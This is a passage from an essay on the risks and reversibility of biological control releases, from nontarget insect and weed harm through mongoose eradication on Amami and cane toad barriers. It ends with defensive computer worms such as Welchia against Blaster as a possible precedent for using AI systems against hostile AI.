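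A rate also doesn't reflect how severe the harm was in each case. The wolfsnail, which may have caused 134 extinctions, counts the same as a gall fly that provided food for some mice.

### Harm that nobody recorded

If researchers notice only some of the harmful agents, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by the share they notice, which nobody knows. If they had noticed one in ten, the six recorded harmful insects would imply a true total of 60, and the rate would be about 2 percent instead of 0.21 percent.

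Hajek and colleagues expect closer study to reveal more harm from released agents, at least locally, but they add that closer study of the pests would equally reveal more harm. Old releases are hard to assess because nobody counted the native species beforehand. After recent releases, the agent may still be too scarce for its effects to show.

Attacks on nontarget species are much more common than proven harm. Hajek and colleagues cite one survey in which 16 percent of 313 parasitoids introduced to North America had been found on nontarget hosts, and another in which 22 percent of 243 agents in Hawaii had.

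Researchers who use different criteria also identify different species as harmful. Hajek and colleagues list 12 insects, released against insects or their relatives, that affected nontarget populations, with eight cases documented and four suspected. Only one of the eight, the fly *Compsilura*, is among Heimpel and Cock's ten, even though Matthew Cock co-wrote both papers. Adding the other seven to Heimpel and Cock's two gives nine species out of 2,384, or 0.38 percent, more than four times the rate in the table.

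Most of the additional agents harmed other natural enemies, usually by competing with them for prey. The wasp *Lysiphlebus testaceipes*, for example, displaced other tiny parasitic wasps in Italy, a change few people would notice.

There is some evidence against extensive undetected harm. If harm simply took a long time to detect, parasitoids released long ago should have more records on native hosts than recent ones, because people have had longer to find them there. An earlier study of North American parasitoids found no such increase. But many native insects are not monitored, so attacks on them could go unrecorded no matter how much time passes.

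### Harm that may not have happened

Some entries on lists of harmful agents are doubtful. The most dramatic of the eight documented cases is the parasitic fly *Bessa remota*, which was released in Fiji against a moth that attacked coconut palms and was blamed for the extinction of both the moth and a native relative. Hajek and colleagues report that a 2006 assessment called for a comprehensive survey before drawing that conclusion. In Japan, a native wasp declined after the release of *Torymus sinensis*, and researchers who had produced hybrids in the laboratory suspected interbreeding. Genetic studies later found that the two species rarely interbreed in the field, so the decline probably has another cause, such as competition.

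A worldwide list of the worst nontarget effects mistakenly included a case from Florida as severe harm. The wasp *Aphytis holoxanthus*, released there in 1960, replaced a native parasitoid on the Florida red scale, a citrus pest that people had accidentally brought from Asia. But the native wasp had only recently begun using this scale, and it is still the dominant parasitoid of another scale insect on southern red cedar.

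Counting releases instead of species raises the rate of harm when a harmful agent is released in many countries and lowers it when a harmless one is. Hinz and colleagues also had to record some attacks more than once. If officials had released an insect against four weeds in one country and it later attacked another plant, nobody could tell which release was responsible, so the researchers recorded the attack for all four releases.

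### Two surveys of weed control agents

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, searched the literature up to May 2012 and graded the damage to each nontarget plant on a five-step scale:

1. Minimal: the agent occasionally feeds on the plant but rarely develops on it.
2. Minor: it causes damage from which the plants recover.
3. Moderate: it reduces reproduction across a population.
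4. Major: it kills plants and has an obvious effect on the population.
5. Massive: it causes a rapid decline or the loss of a species.

Only the top three grades counted as significant. Of the 512 agents released, 469 had no recorded effect on other plants, 33 had minimal effects and six had minor ones. The remaining four, or 0.8 percent, had done moderate harm or worse. These were the cactus moth and three thistle weevils, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, *Larinus planus* and *Trichosirocalus horridus*. Of the weevils, people had deliberately introduced only *R. conicus* and *T. horridus* to the places where they did the damage.

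Suckling and Sforza acknowledged that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but argued that someone would probably have noticed if a plant population had declined. This is plausible for a conspicuous cactus, but less so for a sparse wildflower in a country with few botanists. The 469 agents without recorded effects also include those that never became established. In New Zealand, about 36 percent of weed agents failed to establish.

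Suckling and Sforza's 0.8 percent is close to the 0.96 percent that follows from Heimpel and Cock's list, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Each list has four weed control agents, and only *Rhinocyllus* is on both. Suckling and Sforza assessed indirect effects separately and considered the harm from the knapweed gall flies hypothetical. Together the lists contain seven agents, or 1.4 percent of 512.

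None of these rates include another problem, which was found in the separate assessment of indirect effects. The beetle *Chrysolina quadrigemina* did only minor damage to a native relative of its target, St John's wort. But where it cleared the St John's wort, other weeds such as yellow starthistle often took over, and Suckling and Sforza rated this harm as moderate to major.

Hinz and colleagues searched more widely, starting from a world catalogue of weed control releases and adding earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and information from individual researchers. They counted only field attacks on native or useful plants, not those that affected only invasive relatives of the target. Of 457 agents released by 2008, 60 (13.1 percent) had attacked such plants, compared with the 8.4 percent for which Suckling and Sforza had found any recorded effect. The two surveys used somewhat different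 definitions, but the difference suggests that many attacks are missing from published papers.

Although more attacks were found, Hinz and colleagues judged that only two of the agents responsible, *Rhinocyllus* and *Larinus planus*, could reduce whole populations of nontarget plants. These two make up 0.4 percent of all agents released. Hinz and colleagues classed 44 percent of the cases as spillover, 14 percent as collateral damage and 33 percent as sustained attack, the only kind that can continue without the weed. They knew of no spillover that had reduced a whole population, but they noted that few studies had checked.

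In one of the better-studied cases, the weevil *Mogulones crucifer*, released in Canada in 1997 against houndstongue, also attacked a native plant, *Hackelia micrantha*. Researchers followed the native plant for three years at sites with and without houndstongue. The attack did not persist where houndstongue was absent, and population models indicated that the weevil would reduce houndstongue populations but not those of the native plant.

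Some regions may have few recorded attacks because of gaps in monitoring. Africa (outside South Africa) and Oceania had fewer recorded attacks than their numbers of releases would predict. Hinz and colleagues suggest that these regions have less money and fewer trained people to look for attacks, but also that many of their projects reused agents with a good record elsewhere. Australia has enough trained people but also had few agents with recorded attacks. This may be partly because its native plants are less closely related to the weeds.

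### The Florida audit

Worldwide surveys depend on what people happened to publish. Frank and McCoy (2007), in *The risk of classical biological control in Florida*, instead examined all 60 agents (59 insects and one nematode worm) known to have established in the state by 2003. For each, they used host records from around the world, unpublished state data and specialists' opinions to work out which native species it might attack.

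Frank and McCoy concluded that 24 of the 60 agents could feed on native species. The counts for each family add up to about 50 native species at risk, including 17 fruit flies and 13 leaf-mining moths. Frank and McCoy found no documented case in which an agent had substantially affected any of these species. But researchers had not searched systematically, and an attempt to test the native fruit flies had failed because nobody could collect enough of them.

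Even a perfect search would have left much uncertainty, because 60 agents is a small sample. If each agent had a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm, the probability that none of them did any would be 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or 55 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, that probability would be about 5 percent. Florida's clean record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 10 or 20 percent, but too little to tell a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

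Frank and McCoy also estimated how much harm people might have missed. They first worked back from the 60 established agents to about 191 original introductions, using known rates of establishment. They then applied published estimates of how often introductions affect other species, which ranged from 1.7 to 22.1 percent. After adjustments for the type of agent, this gave between 4 and 47 introductions with some nontarget effect. They assumed that 10 to 20 percent of these effects would change the size of a population, and that 36 percent of those changes would be substantial. At the high end:

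47.23 × 0.20 = 9.45 population changes

9.45 × 0.36 = 3.40 substantial population changes

The lowest estimate of the expected number of substantial changes was 0.13. A second method also gave fewer than ten population changes and fewer than four substantial ones.

The high estimate equals 1.8 percent of the 191 introductions, more than ten times the worldwide figure of 0.13 percent. Frank and McCoy did not claim that either result was correct. Their inputs also came from the same sparse literature they were trying to correct, so the method can estimate the harm in Florida if the state is typical of better-studied places, but it cannot estimate harm that researchers have missed everywhere.

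Florida's good record was partly luck. Frank and McCoy saw no reason to think its practitioners had been more careful than others, and some generalists released there failed to establish populations. One was *Compsilura*, which officials released in Florida in 1915 and 1916, about a decade after the first releases in New England.

### Whether practice improved after the 1960s

On Heimpel and Cock's list, the most recently released agent to do direct harm was the thistle weevil, introduced to North America in 1969. They take this as a sign that practitioners have made progress, but harm from later releases may not have been discovered yet. The weevil's effect on Platte thistle became clear only in the 1990s, and nobody measured *Compsilura*'s effect on silk moths until about 90 years after its first release.

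Some direct harm continued after 1969. Officials released *Trichosirocalus horridus* in 1974, though Suckling and Sforza were unsure that its effect deserved a moderate rating. *Larinus planus* was deliberately released in Canada in 1990, and Hinz and colleagues consider it a threat to the rare Pitcher's thistle.

Records of attack are a better guide to the trend than records of harm, because finding an insect on a nontarget plant takes far less time than showing that the plant is declining. Hinz and colleagues found that nontarget attacks followed 14.8 percent of releases against weeds up to 1960, but 5.3 percent of those between 1991 and 2008. The share of agents causing sustained attack fell from 12 percent to 1 percent. Agents released later had less time to attack other plants, but even the most recent had about a decade before the survey was published. Agents attacked plants that researchers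 had tested and judged safe in only four cases, none of which led to significant harm.

There is less evidence on enemies of insects, but it supports the same conclusion. In Florida, agents imported after 1980 tended to have narrower host ranges than earlier ones, and van Driesche and Hoddle found a similar trend among parasitoids worldwide. The ecologists who surveyed caterpillars on Kauai searched equally hard for old and new arrivals and, according to Hajek and colleagues, documented no nontarget impact from any parasitoid released after 1945.

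Better practice therefore probably explains the fall in direct harm. The evidence for this is good for weed control agents and weaker for enemies of insects. There is no comparable evidence that better practice has reduced indirect harm, which narrower diets do little to prevent. Heimpel and Cock's cases of indirect harm continue into the 1990s.

### Which rate suits which decision

About 1 percent of well-tested, specialist weed control agents released since 1991 caused sustained attack on a nontarget plant. A regulator assessing a similar agent should start from that rate, then adjust it up or down for the local flora. Of the releases that led to nontarget attack, 87 percent in North America affected native plants, compared with 48 percent in Australia.

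The recorded rates of harm by agents released against insects, 0.08 to 0.38 percent, are not reassuring because they rely on poor monitoring. The rate of about 1 percent for weed control agents is a more cautious starting point for estimating their risk, even though weed control agents are a different kind of animal.

No rate of serious harm exists for mammals, toads or fish, because nobody has counted all the releases that did no harm. Someone deciding whether to release one of these animals has to rely on what the same species, or one with similar habits, did elsewhere.

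The comparison with successes is more useful to a government deciding whether to fund biological control, because it will pay for many projects and can expect most of them to fail. For decisions about monitoring, the most relevant figures are the 13 percent of weed control agents already seen on plants other than their targets and the 24 of Florida's 60 agents that might attack native species. Frank and McCoy recommended field studies of the agents with the broadest diets, which in Florida would mean checking 19 species.

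## Whether a released enemy can be confined or withdrawn

A 1 percent chance of serious harm would worry regulators less if they could confine a control agent to the place where they released it, or remove it if something went wrong. Critics of biological control assume that neither is possible, and most attempts at confinement have failed. Removal has now had one large success, on the Japanese island of Amami, where the government has declared the mongoose eradicated.

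### The cactus moth's route to Florida

By the mid-1920s, American prickly pears introduced by settlers covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. In 1925 entomologists imported about 3,000 eggs of the cactus moth (*Cactoblastis cactorum*), an Argentine species whose caterpillars tunnel through the plants in groups and leave them to rot. They bred the moth in huge numbers and distributed its eggs across the infested land. Within about eight years most of the dense prickly pear was dead and farmers were moving back.

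Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had little else to attack. Its success there encouraged its use in places where cacti are native. In 1957 officials released it on Nevis, a Caribbean island of 93 square kilometres, to control native prickly pear that had spread over grazing land. People carried the moth to neighbouring islands, and in 1989 it was found in the Florida Keys. It may have flown or drifted from Cuba, or it may have arrived on imported ornamental cacti, since inspectors in Miami had found its caterpillars in several shipments during the 1980s.

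Among the plants the moth attacked in the Florida Keys was the semaphore cactus, of which botanists then knew only about a dozen in the wild. Conservationists put cages over some of them. The moth kept spreading north to South Carolina and west along the Gulf coast, and it had reached Texas by 2018. Dozens of native prickly pear species grow farther west and south, and Mexican farmers raise prickly pears for food and fodder. The moth was released on Nevis to control a local weed problem, but it put plants at risk in the United States and Mexico, which had no say in the release.

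Mexico had removed the cactus moth by 2009 from two small islands off the Yucatán coast, where it appeared in 2006 and 2007. Workers destroyed infested plants, trapped males, and released moths sterilised with radiation, so that wild females that mated with them produced no young. American agencies used similar methods on the Gulf coast but could not contain the moth there, because it had far more cactus to live on and kept arriving from the east.

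### The harlequin ladybird in Europe

The cactus moth's sponsors wanted it to establish itself, but many of the European growers who bought harlequin ladybirds in the 1980s and 1990s needed them only for a season. By about 2001 the beetle was breeding in the wild in Germany and Belgium, and in 2004 it reached Britain, where nobody had licensed its release.

Even if European countries had banned its sale, the harlequin ladybird might still have arrived from places it had already invaded. Lombaert and colleagues (2010), in *Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird*, compared the genes of wild populations on several continents and concluded that the European invaders came partly from the invasive population in eastern North America and had interbred with the stock sold in Europe.

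The main evidence on native ladybirds comes from volunteers' records. Roy, Adriaens and colleagues (2012), in *Invasive alien predator causes rapid declines of native European ladybirds*, compared records from before and after the harlequin's arrival. Seven of the eight native species they studied in Britain declined substantially, as did five of eight in Belgium. The two-spot ladybird declined by 44 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Belgium within five years.

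Records like these cannot prove what caused the decline. The native ladybirds that disappeared from Utah's alfalfa fields had apparently moved away because aphids were scarce. But the European records cover whole countries, so most beetles that had only moved should have been recorded elsewhere. Harlequins also eat the eggs and larvae of other ladybirds, and chemists have found traces of native species' defensive chemicals in harlequin larvae collected outdoors. Predation probably explains part of the decline, and competition for aphids may explain some of the rest.

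French researchers bred a flightless strain of the harlequin ladybird that stayed on the crop better, and a company sold it. By then the flying form was already in the wild. The flightless strain reduced the risk of escape but did not remove it, because a beetle that cannot fly can still breed and spread slowly.

### A virus released behind a wall

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, released the myxoma virus on his walled estate west of Paris to get rid of the rabbits. Australia had begun using this South American virus against its introduced rabbits two years earlier. The European rabbit is native to Spain and Portugal, and people had spread it northwards over many centuries.

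The wall did not stop the insects that carry the virus. By the end of 1953 the disease had crossed much of France and reached several other countries, including Britain, and over the next few years it killed the great majority of their rabbits. The Iberian lynx and the Spanish imperial eagle live mainly on rabbits, and the loss of prey contributed to their decline. Hunters were furious, while many farmers and foresters were pleased. A French court fined Armand-Delille in 1955, and in 1956 he received a medal for his service to forestry.

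Armand-Delille acted alone, and later bans have not always stopped other people from releasing control agents. In 1993 somebody released wolfsnails on Futuna, where they were illegal. In 1997 New Zealand's government refused to allow another rabbit virus into the country, and within weeks farmers had released it anyway. The same virus had already escaped confinement in 1995, when it spread to the Australian mainland from an island where government scientists were testing it.

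A regulator who refuses an application therefore cannot assume that the control agent will stay away, particularly if it already lives nearby and people are losing money to the pest. Refusal is still worthwhile, since most rejected species never arrive. But the chance that one will arrive anyway weakens any safety plan that relies on everyone with a pest problem obeying the rules.

### Removing the mongooses of Amami

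People released about 30 mongooses on Amami in 1979, and the population had grown to about 10,000 by 2000, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024). The ministry's figure is higher than the 5,400 to 6,800 in other research because it added the next season's young to an estimate of 6,000.

Local governments began trapping mongooses in 1993 to protect crops and poultry rather than wildlife. A pilot study from 1996 found that the Amami rabbit and other native species were disappearing from areas the mongoose had entered, and in 2000 the national and prefectural governments started a programme to eradicate it. They paid hunters for each mongoose caught. The bounty reduced the population but not the area it occupied, because hunters set most of their traps along roads and a mongoose's home range is so small that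 animals deeper in the forest never came near a trap.

In 2005 a new law on invasive species took effect, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment hired a full-time team, the Amami Mongoose Busters. A 2025 ministry brochure describes their methods. The team worked across the whole island, including its steep forest, among the venomous habu snakes that the mongooses had failed to control. They laid more than 30,000 traps and added over 300 automatic cameras. Many of the traps were pipes that killed the mongooses, and the team designed a longer version to avoid catching the endangered Amami spiny rat. From 2008 handlers searched with trained dogs, which followed scent and droppings to occupied burrows.

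The number of mongooses caught each year was a poor guide to how many were left, because the team kept adding traps. The managers instead tracked the catch per 1,000 trap-days (one trap set for one day is one trap-day). This rate fell steadily, and by 2012 the mongoose's range had broken up into separate patches.

Clearing the last patches of mongooses took years. In 2016 the team found a small group living on a roadside slope under nets that held back falling rocks, where traps and dogs could not work properly. They put out bait containing diphacinone, a rat poison, in April 2017 and again in March 2018, and the cameras there recorded no more mongooses. In April 2018 team member Masahiro Nishi caught one elsewhere on the island. It was the only mongoose trapped in two financial years and more than four million trap-days.

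It was also the last. The Japan Times (2024) puts the number captured since 2000 at about 32,000, more than a thousand for every animal released. Neither the declaration nor the brochure gives a total cost, but the labour must have been expensive. The team ran more than two million trap-days a year from 2008 to 2020, and dogs and handlers walked 14,789 kilometres between 2018 and early 2024, when no animals remained to be caught.

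### How to show that an animal is gone

A trap may be empty because no mongooses remain or because one walked past it. The team therefore kept searching after 2018, and statisticians used the results to calculate the probability that none remained.

The reasoning works like this, with invented numbers. Suppose that after the last capture it was equally likely that a few mongooses survived and that none did. Suppose also that a year of searching had a 60 percent chance of finding survivors if there were any, and so a 40 percent chance of missing them. After *n* years without a sign, the probability that the animal is gone is:

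0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4<sup>*n*</sup>)

This gives a 71 percent probability that the mongooses are gone after one year without finding any, and 99 percent after five. But if a year's search would find survivors only 20 percent of the time, five such years would raise the probability to 75 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on knowing how likely a search is to find survivors, and the Amami team had years of data on how many mongooses a given number of traps caught.

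The ministry estimated the probability of eradication with two models, one that worked area by area across the island and one that tracked the number of animals. By March 2024 the estimates were 99.7 and 98.9 percent. Both models used the same field records, so their results are not independent, and a few animals that had learned to avoid traps could have made either estimate too high. But any survivors would have had six years to breed, making them easier to find. An expert panel accepted the result, and the ministry declared the mongoose eradicated on 3 September 2024.

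It then began removing the traps but kept using cameras and dogs, because mongooses still live on Okinawa and could arrive in cargo. A plan published in 2024 sets out what to do if one arrives.

### Why other islands still have mongooses

Before Amami, which covers 712 square kilometres, people had eradicated mongooses from nine islands, each around one square kilometre or less by the ministry's account. Introduced mongooses have become established on at least 76 islands worldwide.

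Okinawa's main island is the closest comparison. It has the same climate, government and target snake as Amami, and Amami's mongooses came from there. Yet The Japan Times (2024) reported no prospect of eradicating mongooses on Okinawa, although control in the north was making progress. Okinawa is only about 1.7 times as large as Amami, so size cannot be the whole reason. Mongooses had been on Okinawa since 1910 and had about 90 years to spread before anyone seriously tried to remove them. On Amami, the full programme began 21 years after the release, when mongooses occupied about half the island.

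Bounties alone have a poor record against mongooses. Barbados introduced one in 1905 and still has mongooses. As the animals become scarce, each takes longer to catch, so a hunter paid per animal gives up when the work matters most. He may also have reason to leave some to breed. On Amami, salaried staff made the final progress, and they were paid the same even for a year in which they caught nothing.

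Eradication on the larger sugar islands would take a much larger effort. Amami had about 42 traps per square kilometre. At that density Jamaica, with nearly 11,000 square kilometres, would need more than 460,000, and trappers would have to maintain them among nearly three million people and their dogs, cats and chickens. Better poisons or other new methods might reduce the number, but nobody has shown that eradication is feasible on an island of that size.

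The mongoose was also comparatively easy to find. It takes bait, leaves a scent that dogs can follow, and is large enough to trigger a camera. It usually has one litter a year, of about two young. An insect or a flatworm breeds faster and can live unnoticed under a leaf. Small, fast-breeding animals can still be eradicated, as the cactus moth was from the Mexican islands. But workers there had a short list of plants to search, began at once, and had a valuable crop on the mainland to protect.

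### Holding the cane toad out of the Pilbara

A female cane toad can lay tens of thousands of eggs at a time, so a settled population is very hard to remove. Judy Dunlop, an ecologist at Curtin University, says that if toads settled in the Pilbara, a dry region of northwestern Australia they have not yet reached, eradicating them from that region alone would be virtually impossible and cost billions of dollars. Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* reports a study she led, which predicts that without intervention toads will arrive by 2041, colonise three-quarters of the region and threaten 25 native species.

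One team wants to stop cane toads south of Broome, where the Great Sandy Desert comes close to the sea. Toads spread during the wet season, but in the dry season they need water every few days, and nearly all the permanent water in this corridor is supplied for cattle. Replacing open dams with concrete tanks and troughs that toads can't enter would leave a dry gap too wide for them to cross. Any toads that moved into it during the rains would die when the ground dried out.

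Particle, a Western Australian science magazine, reported that the state government would pay for the first stage of a 150-kilometre barrier against cane toads. In November 2026, the Perth radio station 6PR announced in *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026) that the project had its final funding and approval. The mining company Rio Tinto and its joint-venture partners are providing A$28 million over five years, according to finanzen.at's *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads* (2026). The zone covers 7,500 square kilometres and six cattle stations. Starting in 2027, workers there will alter or close off 685 pieces of water equipment. Earlier plans from Curtin University counted 150 water points, so a single point presumably has several tanks, troughs or dams.

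Earlier funding of A$12 million brings the budget to A$40 million, a small fraction of what Dunlop expects eradication to cost. UA.News' *Western Australia to create waterless barrier against cane toads*, which relays a report by Australia's ABC, puts the toads about 100 kilometres from Broome and says construction will take two to five years. Toads could therefore reach the northern edge of the zone before it is finished.

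Dunlop says that changing water points in this way has worked elsewhere, but nobody has yet used it to stop the main invasion. One leaking trough or an unusually wet year could let toads through, and a truck could carry them past the barrier. The equipment will also need repair for as long as there are toads to the north, but the new funding lasts five years. The mining companies have a reason to continue, because the loss of native species in the Pilbara could make their projects more expensive and harder to get approved.

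The barrier will not protect the Kimberley, which lies north of it and where toads have already spread. Seawater still protects some places within the toad's general range, including Groote Eylandt and the Tiwi Islands, which are refuges for northern quolls. On the mainland, conservationists have tried to teach predators to avoid toads. National Indigenous Times' *Kimberley Rangers key to preventing native species extinction* describes a plan by Georgia Ward-Fear of Macquarie University to release very small toads just ahead of the invasion. A predator that eats one falls ill but survives, and then avoids the large toads that would have killed it. Indigenous rangers help choose the places with the most wildlife to protect.

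In 2024 Ward-Fear and her colleagues reported that populations of yellow-spotted monitors persisted where the team had released young toads and collapsed where it had not. This is encouraging because these lizards have recovered so poorly elsewhere. But the method requires releasing more of the invader, which is easier to justify where toads are about to arrive anyway. Later generations of predators must also learn to avoid toads. They may learn from small toads bred locally, but they may first meet one large enough to kill them.

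A third approach uses cane toad tadpoles, which eat newly laid toad eggs until they turn into toads. Rick Shine, Maciej Maselko and their colleagues at Macquarie University have used gene editing to produce tadpoles that cannot make the hormone needed for this change, so they stay in the water, grow large and keep eating eggs. The researchers were still testing them in captivity in 2025, and a release would need approval from Australia's gene technology regulator.

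Tadpoles that never become adults cannot breed, so people could withdraw this control agent by no longer stocking ponds with it. This also limits its usefulness, because it cannot spread through the toad's range by itself, and somebody would have to keep rearing tadpoles and carrying them to water. The vedalia beetle cost little because a few hundred insects multiplied and spread unaided. A control agent that people can easily withdraw loses most of that advantage.

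### Wildlife after the predator has gone

On Amami, removing the mongoose was enough for native animals to start recovering. Camera traps and night-time counts along a forest road showed rabbits, spiny rats, woodcocks and several endemic frogs increasing or spreading as mongooses declined. These animals had survived in parts of the island, probably because the mongoose never occupied all of it, so they could move back by themselves. They still face stray cats, which the ministry now considers the most dangerous predator on the island.

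On Moorea, by contrast, the wolfsnail was still there and most of the tree snails were gone. Gerlach, in *Partula tree snails and the Euglandina threat*, saw no realistic prospect of eliminating the wolfsnail and concluded that *Partula* would have to live alongside it. The snails available for reintroduction came from zoos and laboratories. Geneticists had begun keeping *Partula* in the 1960s to study inheritance, and a rescue programme grew from those colonies when the wild populations collapsed.

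*Partula tohiveana*, from the eastern valleys of Moorea, was nearly lost in captivity too, with only four alive in 1988. *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes its return from those four snails, after about 20 generations in artificial conditions.

The first attempt, in 1995, used a fenced reserve, which failed when wolfsnails got in. In about 2015, workers building another enclosure on Tahiti found surviving *Partula clara* on Tahitian chestnut trees. They suspected that the tall, dry, bare trunks discouraged wolfsnails from climbing, so they began releasing captive-bred snails onto unfenced trees. They fixed pots of snails to the trunks and marked each shell with paint, using a different colour every year, so an unmarked snail must have been born in the wild.

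Most of the released snails vanished within months, and it was seldom clear whether they had died or moved out of sight. The team searched the canopy with a drone and cameras on long poles, without much success. But they found a newborn *P. tohiveana* in September 2016 and two wild-born adults, on separate occasions, in 2018. In September 2024 they found four wild-born adults and 13 juveniles at the main release site. A year later they found a snail 10 metres outside the site, the first sign that the population was expanding. In 2025 the species' official status changed from extinct in the wild to critically endangered. Gerlach and colleagues know of no other invertebrate that people have re-established after it became extinct in the wild.

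The team calls this only a first step and warns that a few wild-born adults may not make a lasting population. All but one of the snails were living less than a metre above the ground, in dense climbing pandanus, rather than where the plan had predicted. Predators should have been able to reach them there, but the tangled stems may make a snail's trail hard to follow. The wolfsnail has also become scarce throughout the Society Islands and has died out on some of them, for unknown reasons. The flatworm *Platydemus manokwari* is now the main danger, and the team has seen it eating the released snails. If the wolfsnail had stayed as common as it was in the 1980s, the same releases might well have failed.

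Other species are at an earlier stage. More populations of *P. taeniata*, which never completely disappeared from Moorea, have become established since 2019. Popular Science's *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat* (2026) reports wild-born young of *P. nodosa*. A photograph from the Zoological Society of London in Good News Post's *Over 7,000 'Glow-in-the-Dark' Snails Return to Island Homes* shows the first wild-born juvenile *P. varia* on its native island of Huahine.

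Nearly 7,000 snails were returned to four islands in 2025, the largest number so far, according to ZSL's *7,000 'glow-in-the-dark' snails return to island homes* (2025). Published totals for the whole programme differ: the British and Irish zoo association BIAZA gave more than 21,000 after the 2024 releases, while Popular Science gave just over 17,000 in September 2026. Many thousands of snails and about a decade of work have produced a few small wild populations.

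Conservationists can reintroduce only species that someone collected alive before they died out in the wild. Of the 51 *Partula* species that Gerlach and colleagues count in the Society Islands, at least 29 are extinct and ten survive only in captivity. *Partula exigua* cannot be reintroduced because nobody kept it in captivity.

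## Computer programs released to hunt other programs

Several programmers have also released worms to remove other worms. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. These releases are the closest precedent for proposals to use AI systems against hostile AI systems. Like the vedalia beetle, such a worm needs only a small release, because it multiplies and finds its target unaided. Its programmer can also make every copy delete itself on a set date, which no entomologist could do with the beetle.

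Reaper, the first program released to hunt another, caused no known trouble. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and then wrote Reaper, which moved through the same network and deleted them. Nobody seems to have recorded how many copies Reaper deleted. Removing them was easy because Creeper did no damage, the network joined only a few dozen computers, and Thomas and Tomlinson worked for the same company.

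### Welchia against Blaster

Later hunters entered computers without their owners' knowledge. On 16 July 2003 Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows and published a patch to repair it. Many computers still lacked the patch on 11 August, when a worm called Blaster began to exploit the flaw. A second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, appeared on 18 August. Nobody has publicly identified its author. According to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*, Welchia deleted Blaster if it was present, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

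Welchia overloaded the networks it was supposed to protect. Each copy sent out a stream of messages to find more machines. In InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, Vincent Weafer of the antivirus company Symantec said this traffic was swamping large organisations and preventing their staff from cleaning up after Blaster. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* also blamed too many computers on the same network downloading the patch at once.

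The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software. It had not yet installed the patch, because faulty patches in the past had led it to test each one first. It was about to install the patch when Welchia, the worm released to hunt Blaster, got in and slowed web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The network had about 97,000 users at the time. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and told a security mailing list that this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

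The Associated Press reported in *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* that the airline had to check in passengers by hand across the country. A news story posted to NANOG (2003), a mailing list for network operators, said most flights that day were delayed by 25 minutes, though layoffs and a recent power cut had already slowed the airline's service. In Kentucky, Welchia affected hundreds or thousands of state computers, including those that handled food stamps and child support.

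Five weeks after its release, Welchia reached the US State Department. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that officials closed the connection with embassies and consulates for nine hours, and that consular staff could not run background checks on visa applicants. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, the department denied that the worm had infected the database used for those checks, which held nearly 15 million records on suspected terrorists and criminals.

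### Whether the cure was worse

Nobody measured the two worms in the same way, so any comparison is rough, and even the estimates of Blaster's size vary widely. In a news report by Roberts (2003), one researcher put it at 30,000 machines just after the outbreak. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* reported more than 150,000 a few days later, and Microsoft said its removal tool had helped to clean 8 million computers in January 2004. Nextgov reported that Welchia infected hundreds of thousands.

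Blaster made computers crash and restart. It closed Maryland's motor vehicle offices for an afternoon and affected some emergency computers in Ontario while the province was recovering from a blackout. A survey of 19 research universities found that they spent an average of $299,579 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants. Welchia may have caused some of that spending, since many people at the time classed it as a Blaster variant.

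But Blaster had not caused widespread connection problems when the SANS centre wrote its update, and its planned attack on a Microsoft website proved harmless. Lewinski (2004), who worked at an internet provider, wrote in a message to NANOG that Welchia accounted for about half of all the provider's incoming traffic flows. Blaster probably damaged more individual computers, while Welchia did more damage to the networks connecting them.

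Welchia's damage would have been justified only if the program had prevented much of Blaster's, and it was released too late to do so. Researchers who monitored an unused block of internet addresses saw Blaster's activity begin to fall within eight hours of the outbreak. It then halved about every 12 hours for roughly four days, as people patched or disconnected their machines. Most of the decline therefore came before Welchia's release. Blaster's decline could make Welchia look effective, much as the giant African snail's collapse did for the wolfsnail.

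The evidence suggests that Welchia did more harm than good. It deleted copies of Blaster and must have protected some computers whose owners would never have acted, but Microsoft said Welchia sometimes failed to install the patch, and it did not eliminate Blaster. In the late summer of 2004, researchers still saw Blaster coming from as many as 4,100 addresses a day, compared with about 106,000 at its peak. A year later, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies daily, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*.

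### The expiry date

Welchia's author had programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004, and this worked. Lewinski wrote on 16 January that the worm was "basically dead". In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004), Van Dussen, who had tracked the infection since August, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of infected machines. On the rest, the worm apparently deleted itself when the computer restarted in the new year. These are only two operators' impressions, but both operators saw traffic return to normal.

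No one has ever removed wolfsnails from the wild as easily as an expiry date removes a program. But the date came too late to help the Navy, whose network was overwhelmed on the day of the release, or the State Department, whose shutdown also came long before the program expired. An expiry date limits how long a program can do damage, but the amount of damage it does before then depends on how fast it spreads.

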